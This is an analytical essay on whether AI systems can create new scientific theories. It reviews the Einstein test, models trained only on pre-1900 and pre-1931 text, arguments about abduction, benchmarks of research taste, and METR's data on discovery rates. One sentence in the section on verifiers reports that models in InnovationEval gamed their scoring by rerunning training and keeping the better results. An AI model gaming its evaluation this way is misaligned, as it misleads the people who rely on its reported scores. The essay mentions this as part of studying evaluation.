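Einstein then pursued the idea for eight years with little help from observations. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein returned to this approach in 1915. On 18 November he announced that the theory explained Mercury's orbit, and a week later he presented the final equations. Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight near the Sun in 1919.

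Leslie suggests in the newsletter *The Ruffian* that deep convictions guide what scientists search for during such periods. Leslie's example is Michael Faraday, whose idea of the electromagnetic field came partly from a religious belief that nature's separate forces must have an underlying unity.

Sometimes observations cannot settle the choice between two theories. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein dropped the ether in 1905 and changed the meaning of time instead. Both theories used the same equations to relate the measurements of moving observers, so physicists had to choose between them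 on other grounds, such as simplicity.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915. 张 reports that Hassabis made the proposal at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

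The test is meant to measure an ability that famous proofs do not demonstrate. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports Hassabis's view that solving a conjecture is not enough and that AI would need to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, so a model trained on a complete library from 1911 could have learned the central idea from it. The model would still have to repeat Einstein's work from 1912 to 1915, which was mostly a search for the right mathematics. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do that part if given Einstein's assumptions. Testing whether AI can find the equivalence principle would require a cutoff of 1906 or earlier.

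### Hla's pre-1900 model

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, used an earlier cutoff. According to 张's summary of a report in *Nature*, Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. The prompts described physical effects that scientists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, in which a person inside a closed, accelerating lift sees objects fall just as they would under gravity.

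In its best answer, about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. It tended to imitate the language of old physics texts without working out how the effects were related.

Even the partial success is hard to interpret. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so a model trained on old books could repeat a similar idea without new insight. The phrase also stands out only to a reader who knows what physicists discovered later.

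The failure is also ambiguous. Hla's description of the lift gave the model much of the insight that led to general relativity, but the model still could not continue from there, so it evidently lacked more than the ability to think of the equivalence principle.

The training data may explain part of this. Many of the most important physics papers of the 1890s were in German, but Hla's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists English-language books and historical newspapers as the sources. Nine of the ten documents in the page's preview come from American newspapers.

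Hla also filtered out texts that seemed to come from after 1900. The filter rejects any document that contains a word such as "photon" or "spacetime", refers to later years at least five times, or combines three or more ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation". The last rule reduces leaks, but it could remove genuine physics from the 1890s, when radiation was a central topic.

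### Talkie, the 1930 model

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training a larger model, talkie, on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training text came to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

Talkie cannot take Hassabis's test, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by its 1930 cutoff. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later advances, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the 1942 patent for xerography. The results they reported in April concern simpler abilities. For example, they showed talkie a few short programs in Python, a language invented some 60 years after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. It solved a small share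 of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them.

The training text also contained information from after 1930. A smaller version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and list laws from his presidency. The full version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks like these can come from a modern book with the wrong recorded date or an old book with a modern introduction.

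Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old sources such as etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but later used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to converse with it. They acknowledge that this made some of its behaviour anachronistic.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks for leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One measures how improbable a description of each event and its date is to the model, which should rise for events after the cutoff. The other tests whether the model can recall the event. These checks find broad leaks well, but a single modern paragraph about curved space could invalidate a test of relativity, so researchers would also need to search the training text for the specific theory they are testing.

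### What a small model's failure shows

Both historical models are small by current standards, so their failures say little about what AI can do. A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. For talkie that gives

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²².

This is about a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Levine and colleagues mention Hla's model but call talkie the largest historical model they know of, so Hla's is smaller. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest.

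The poor quality of digitized old text widens the gap. The software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. More accurate modern software tended to insert modern facts, so it didn't solve the problem.

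Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT. That would be a large improvement on talkie, but the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026 are far more capable than the first ChatGPT. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as these by the same method.

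Comparing a historical model with a modern one of the same size would make the historical model's failures more informative. Levine and colleagues have already trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but using text from the web. If a modern twin could not derive general relativity even when given the equivalence principle and the necessary mathematics, the historical model's failure would show only that both models were too weak. If the twin succeeded, the historical model might have failed because it could not find new assumptions.

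### Why modern models cannot simply take the test

A current model has the necessary ability, but its training data also covers relativity. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, telling the model to behave as if it had an earlier training cutoff does not reliably remove that knowledge.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an attempt to hide the subject instead. The researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs came from history and two were artificial. The researchers kept the real names in some trials and renamed everything in others. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

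| Rival explanations | Real names | Renamed, with data on fit | Renamed, without data on fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two artificial pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five pairs | 87% | 48% | 53% |

When the theories had their real names, the model could rely on its training data about each episode. When the names were changed, it did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception, because one of its formulas is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Changing the names is therefore not enough to disguise general relativity from a modern model, which makes this famous example of a new theory among the hardest to use in a fair test. The experiment used a small model from 2025, so a newer one might be better at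 comparing unfamiliar theories.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy argues that today's language models would fail even a perfectly fair version of the test. The argument uses three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction works out what a rule implies. If every bean in a bag is white and a bean came from the bag, it must be white.
- Induction finds a rule from examples. If many beans from the bag are white, probably all of them are.
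- Abduction guesses an explanation. If the beans in the bag are white and there is a white bean on the table, perhaps it came from the bag.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data. A system trained to reduce its errors would have found almost nothing to correct.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either. Deduction starts from axioms, and Einstein needed new ones.
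3. Einstein must therefore have used abduction to reach the equivalence principle.
4. He did so by imagining physical experiences, such as falling or standing in an accelerating lift.
5. Language models learn from text and have no physical experience to draw on, so they are "structurally incapable" of this leap.

Zahavy concludes that AI needs world models, which are simulations of physical environments where it can act and see what happens. For example, an AI system would need to be able to cut the cable of a simulated lift as well as watch a video of a lift.

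The claim about induction is right about the observations but leaves out contradictions between theories, which a system can look for as well as mistakes in predictions. For example, special relativity conflicted with Newton's gravity. Zahavy accepts that AI could find this conflict in the literature, much as it finds a bug in code, and classifies the step of proposing a field theory of gravity as deduction. The main remaining obstacle is therefore choosing the axioms.

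Although nobody can deduce an axiom from nothing, a system can propose many sets of possible axioms, deduce what follows from each and discard those that fail. Zahavy accepts part of this, suggesting that AI could remove mistaken assumptions by trying different subsets of the axioms. Whether such a search would ever reach the equivalence principle depends on how many candidates there are and how easily the system can test them. These constraints would make new theories hard, but not necessarily impossible, for AI to find.

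Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both applying a known rule and inventing a new one, but only inventing a rule leads to a new framework. The astronomers who looked for Vulcan applied a known rule, which is abduction in Peirce's standard form. They knew that unseen planets disturb orbits, saw a disturbance in Mercury's orbit and wrongly inferred an unseen planet. Einstein invented a new rule. A model could therefore become very good at Peirce's form of abduction without producing a new framework.

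The steps about physical experience are the weakest. They rely largely on Einstein's own account of how he thought, which shows one route to the theory but does not rule out others. A model can also reason about the lift from a description of a few sentences, such as Hla's. Current evidence on how well models do this is limited. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) calls models' capacity for abduction "poorly understood" and introduces a test for it named Elenchos.

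A recent result in mathematics also counts against the strongest version of the argument. Zahavy limits the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, but holds that every discipline needs the abductive leap. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan saw small new abstractions in the AI's refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and did not think the AI had reached it by brute force. If he is right, an AI system has created concepts, at least minor ones, without physical experiences such as falling.

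In that case, though, someone had already stated the conjecture, and the axioms of mathematics did not change. Mullainathan also distinguishes the result from a breakthrough like Einstein's. Zahavy could therefore call the whole proof deduction. But then deduction would include inventing useful concepts, and Zahavy would have to explain why a system that can invent them for a proof cannot invent them for a theory of physics.

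### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy also cites an experiment in which a model had ample data but did not find the underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, including Mullainathan, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict the orbits of planets would progress from accurate predictions, like Kepler's, to something like Newton's law of gravity.

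They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then gave the model a little further training to predict the force on each planet, which should be

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²,

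where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that had already worked out Newton's law would need only a few examples. This one predicted the forces poorly.

To see what rule the model was using, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to match the model's predictions. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a single mass. Three did not include distance. The same program found the correct law every time when it analysed a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

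Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts instead of one general law. These shortcuts can predict how an orbit continues but fail on a new task that depends on the same physics.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this accurately, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

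Their most revealing change was to the number of past positions the model could use. In Newton's physics, the current position and the previous one are almost enough to calculate the next:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Gravity causes the acceleration, so calculating the force is very useful for a model given only two positions. Liu and colleagues tested whether the model does this by measuring how accurately they could read certain quantities from its internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

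| Past positions available | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it had only two positions, it calculated a quantity very close to Newton's gravitational force. Models of this kind can therefore represent the right concept if their design encourages it.

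However, Liu and colleagues supplied the insight that the experiment was meant to find. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they also knew to look for force. The model never wrote down an equation.

The model that fitted ellipses also predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately, because it was less sensitive to noise. If researchers had judged the models only by their predictions, they would have kept Kepler's approach and rejected Newton's. Pursuing better scores can therefore lead researchers away from a new framework, even when the scores are accurate and easy to calculate. According to 张, Mullainathan suggests also grading AI systems on how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain.

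These were small models trained only on orbits, so a large language model may not fail in the same way. Still, the results show that accurate prediction is weak evidence of a new theory. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, Walker (2025) makes a similar point about AlphaFold, whose predictions do not explain the physics of how proteins fold.

### Few cases and late recognition

Even if AI could create new theoretical frameworks, people might not know for some time, because scientists have taken decades to accept many important theories. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance from its publication in 1866 until 1900. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s. In 1984, Dan Shechtman reported quasicrystals, whose atoms form ordered patterns that never repeat. The leading chemist Linus Pauling insisted that they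 were ordinary crystals, but Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

New frameworks are also rare. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists produce one every ten years on average, at random times. An AI system as productive as all scientists combined would then have about a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) of producing none in three years. The lack of an accepted example by the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot create one.

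Forecasters have much better data on routine experiments and new techniques than on new theories. They can test AI on hundreds of routine experiments or open problems and plot its success rate over time. They have no such curve for paradigm-level theory, and the best-known historical examples are in every modern model's training data.

It can be difficult to judge whether AI has contributed to a paradigm-level theory. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantising gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. If physicists eventually adopt it, AI may already have made such a contribution. For now it is one of many proposals in the field.

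### What would count as success

A convincing historical test would need to meet several conditions:

- The training text ends before anyone published the central idea, and a targeted search finds no leaks about it.
- The prompts describe what scientists knew at the time, without pointing to the anomaly that later proved important or supplying the thought experiment that explained it.
- The model chooses its preferred theory itself. If people who know the answer search thousands of outputs for a promising phrase, they will probably find one.
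- The theory makes numerical predictions. For general relativity, these would include the extra 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit and the amount by which the Sun bends starlight.
- The model also recognises when the old theory is right. A system that always proposed a revolution would do well on Mercury and badly on Uranus, where the answer really was another planet.

Such a test would help distinguish between the two forecasts, because physicists already know the answer and could check the model's theory quickly. Under the checkability forecast, AI should pass the test about as early as it solves other problems that are equally easy to check. If capable models kept failing the test while solving those other problems, that would support the tier-by-tier forecast.

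The best early evidence for a new theory would be independent researchers using its concepts to ask questions they could not have asked before. Stronger evidence would be a confirmed prediction that contradicts the existing theory. Confirming such a prediction for a theory of quantum gravity could take decades, because most of the effects that would distinguish between competing theories are far too small for current instruments to detect. Physicists would also share the credit, because they identified the conflict between gravity and quantum mechanics long ago. VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for November's results.

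## Choosing problems and judging results

Work in every tier depends on choices that the tiers do not describe. A geneticist doing routine experiments has to pick a gene to delete, and someone inventing a technique has to know when to abandon an approach. Einstein had to decide that a theory that fitted nearly all the data needed replacing. Researchers call the skill behind these choices research taste, which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results.

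Taste affects the speed of research as well as its quality. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in AI models, argues that taste makes computing power go further, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from each one.

### Choosing a question

AI models can predict fairly well where a field is heading. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Because the test scores models on how well they predict what people will do, a model with a better idea than anyone in the field would score badly. TastyBench has a similar limitation. Models did poorly when asked which papers would gain citations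 fastest, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste.

In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physics professor Matthew Schwartz describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude. Claude then found similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

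Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested the choice of question separately from the design of the study. They asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed paper by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Nearly all the models released in 2026 won on design, but they mostly lost on the value of the question.

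Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, which may have helped the models with design. The result about questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers can't tell whether the models are poor at judging what matters or the field has no consistent standard for them to learn.

### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to find cases where experts agree. Their benchmark tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred.

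Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, spending about six minutes on each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

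Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. On the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the benchmark's answer 60% of the time. The others did not clearly beat chance.

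A score of 60% means about 55 correct answers out of 92, nine more than guessing would give on average. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 0.051,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. On that basis, Fable 5 is probably worse than the experts but may be hardly better than a coin.

The pairs are not independent, though, because one proposal can appear in up to ten of them. If each of the 50 proposals appeared only once, there would be 25 pairs, and the interval would run from about 41% to 79%. The true uncertainty probably lies between these two cases. The wider interval includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the experts' 77%.

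Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. A model that guessed would get at least 55 answers right about 4% of the time, so at least one of 19 independent guessers would have a roughly even chance of doing so. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

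Newer models did not do better. Baig and colleagues tested several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, and none scored clearly above chance. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark could fail to detect a small improvement.

### Choosing the next experiment

The evidence is more favourable to AI once someone has chosen the question. Sherburn's benchmark, TasteVal, has eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs the experiments and draws conclusions, but a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. This prevents a model from doing well merely because it writes better code.

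Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who matches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the expert's taste. On this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 showed 2.3 times the taste shown in the best human attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead, but the size of its lead is unclear.

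Sherburn's estimate of the rate of improvement depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the leading models' advantage in computing has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not increased. Newer models seem to reach a given score much sooner, but their final scores are not much higher.

Opus 5.5 did less well with laboratory biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics, gave agents the records the laboratory had at the time, and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so they failed partly because they did not recognise which facts mattered.

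In TasteVal, a model can try an experiment, see the result and correct its course. In LabBench, the model makes a single decision, which is compared with the laboratory's own, and the laboratory's decision may not have been the best available.

### Anthropic's comparison with its staff

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) compares models' choices of next step with those of the company's researchers, using real sessions in which the researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

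Every moment in the set was one where a person had chosen badly, so, as Anthropic notes, these figures do not mean that the models have better judgement than its staff. In 127 other moments, described in a footnote, the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined. If researchers go astray in a share *q* of their decisions, the model's overall chance of making the better suggestion is about

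0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*).

This is more than one half only when *q* is above 0.68. Mythos Preview would therefore have better judgement overall only if researchers made the wrong decision more than two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments. However, the judge was also a Claude model and may have rated suggestions like its own more highly.

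Anthropic also had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In roughly a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

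### Two rejected papers

In the July 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested how well agents chose experiments and judged the results when given a research question. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave it to an agent that could not see the paper. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

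One question was about personas, the characters that a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble the data it learned from. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 ("reject") and the detector paper got 1 ("strong reject").

The reviewers had no complaint about the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with rented computers by themselves. The reviewers also liked the literature searches and thought the first hypotheses were reasonable, since they resembled their own early ideas. The agents went wrong when they had to decide what to do with those ideas:

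- The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agent had apparently picked its five main personality traits by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular.
- The detector agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then changed its aim and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

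The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, including one of their own that never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found that these reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, along with minor ones, and that the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims, and never started over.

The agents were better at checking details. When a new test seemed to reverse the detector agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that either agent had misrepresented its results to make them more appealing. An agent can apparently report each experiment honestly and still draw a conclusion that the experiments don't support.

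Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The design may also have encouraged weak negative results, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed. But the reviewers' judgments were not borderline, and GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when the team gave it the detector question.

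The team had asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so they had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

### Is taste a separate ability?

One view is that taste is separate from the abilities AI has gained so quickly, and that AI will acquire it later. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at agentic work in August, yet they scored near chance on TASTE. One possible reason is that developers can automatically reward a model during training when its code passes a test, but have no comparable way to score the value of a question. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a competent researcher from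 a great one.

Anthropic also presents the opposite case, that models may fail at taste for a time and then learn it, as they learned to explain jokes. The improvement on TasteVal fits this view. Its supporters can also argue that models look weak on questions because the experts' labels are noisy. The researchers in *TASTE* had little time, and a reader of the paper on the forum LessWrong doubted that either people or models had the resources to give a considered opinion.

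Random noise in the labels cannot explain much of the gap on TASTE. If one proposal in each pair is better and each expert independently identifies it with probability *a*, two experts agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 77% when *a* is about 87%. A model that matches one expert's labels 60% of the time would then identify the better proposal about 64% of the time. Correcting for noise raises the model's score by four points but leaves it 23 points behind the experts.

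A bias in how the models read the task explains more. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions, like the researchers', said not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but only 60% overall, so it must have got about four of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

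Baig and colleagues analysed the experts' discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what makes research valuable. More careful reading would not remove those differences, and a model trained on the labels might learn the preferences of ten people instead of which research succeeds.

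The evidence suggests that models choose experiments better as their general ability improves, at least in AI research where they can see results and try again. The evidence on how well they choose questions is too weak to decide between the two views. A better test would be to carry out the proposals and compare the results. Baig and colleagues modelled their projects on fellowship projects that take one or two researchers four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, testing all 50 proposals would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing.

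## How the cost of checking shapes the order of progress

Testing those 50 proposals would take decades of work because nobody can be sure a research proposal is good without carrying it out. Checking a proof in Lean takes far less work because a computer can do it without anyone reading the proof. According to the checkability forecast, differences like this are the main reason AI reaches some results before others.

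### The cost of a confirmed result

Suppose an AI system generates candidate results, such as proofs, programs or drug molecules. Let *g* be the average cost of generating a candidate, *v* the average cost of checking it and *p* the probability that it is right. The system needs 1/*p* candidates on average to get one right, and someone has to pay for generating and checking them all:

cost of a confirmed result = (*g* + *v*) / *p*

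These illustrative figures compare a check by a program with a check in a laboratory:

| | Program, *v* = $1 | Laboratory, *v* = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = $50 and *p* = 1/20 | $1,020 | $401,000 |
| Generating costs half as much (*g* = $25) | $520 | $400,500 |
| The success rate doubles (*p* = 1/10) | $510 | $200,500 |

Halving the cost of generating candidates nearly halves the cost of a result that a program can check, but it cuts the cost of a result that a laboratory must check by only about 0.1%. Doubling the candidates' success rate halves the cost in both cases.

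A laboratory therefore benefits from AI mainly when AI reduces the number of bad candidates it tests. Suppose it first screens 1,000 candidates with a simulation that costs $1 each. Fifty of the candidates are right, and the simulation passes 40 of those along with 95 wrong ones. Generating and screening the 1,000 candidates costs $51,000, and testing the 135 that pass costs $2.7 million. Each of the 40 confirmed results then costs about $69,000, roughly a sixth of the original figure.

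### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that checks are always accurate. Suppose instead that a verifier passes every correct candidate and 5% of incorrect ones. If one candidate in 20 is correct, about half of those that pass will be wrong. If only one in 1,000 is correct, 98% of those that pass will be wrong. Hard problems, where few candidates are correct, therefore need much stricter verifiers than easy ones.

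A verifier can also accurately check the wrong thing. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems were based on a misreading of the question. An agent that searches for a high score may also find a flaw in the scoring, as the models in InnovationEval did when they repeated training runs and kept the better results.

The formula also leaves out time. If each attempt depends on the result of the last one, 20 attempts take 20 minutes when a check takes a minute, and more than a year when it takes three weeks. A laboratory can run all 20 at once, but then no attempt can use the results of the others. Zitnik describes the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy, which makes it hard for an AI system to learn from its mistakes.

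Finally, cheap checks help developers train better models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A million checks cost $1 million at $1 each and $20 billion at $20,000 each. Cheap checking therefore lowers *v* and can also raise *p* for a whole kind of work. This would widen AI's lead in checkable fields, unless the skills models learn there also help them elsewhere.

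### METR's comparison of discovery rates

If ease of checking matters this much, discoveries should have sped up most in fields where results are easy to check. METR tested something close to this in August 2026 in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which collects public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms and looks for a change in pace around January 2026. It counts discoveries whether or not AI was involved, so its main results do not depend on deciding how much credit AI deserves.

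Security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, showed the sharpest rise:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | Nearly 3 times |

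The last column assumes that each project continues at the same pace for the rest of the year. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. For Firefox, only 11% of the reports mention AI, so people may have used it without mentioning it or may have searched harder.

Vulnerability counts exaggerate the growth in serious discoveries. In cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities marked as AI finds were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10%. Some of that difference may disappear, because attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw.

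METR found that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated somewhat. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which it disproved in three or more dimensions. METR called this weak evidence.

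That finding is out of date. The comparison listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, so it predates the solution to Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's October papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

None of the third group's seven public measures of algorithmic progress showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for the contest.

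METR suggests four possible reasons why some fields have accelerated more than others:

- Spending. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve algorithms.
- Difficulty. Language models may be better suited to some kinds of discovery, either because of their training or because of the problems themselves.
- Disclosure. Companies may keep their discoveries secret, especially those that improve AI.
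- Data. A real acceleration is harder to see in a field with poor records.

People have more reason to pay for thousands of attempts when they can tell cheaply which ones worked, so a forecast based on spending is not entirely separate from one based on how cheaply results can be checked.

### Why the algorithm records are awkward

Most of the algorithm records are easy to check, which is a problem for the forecast based on checkability. A computer can time a training run, measure a compressed file or play two chess programs against each other. METR also finds the result puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

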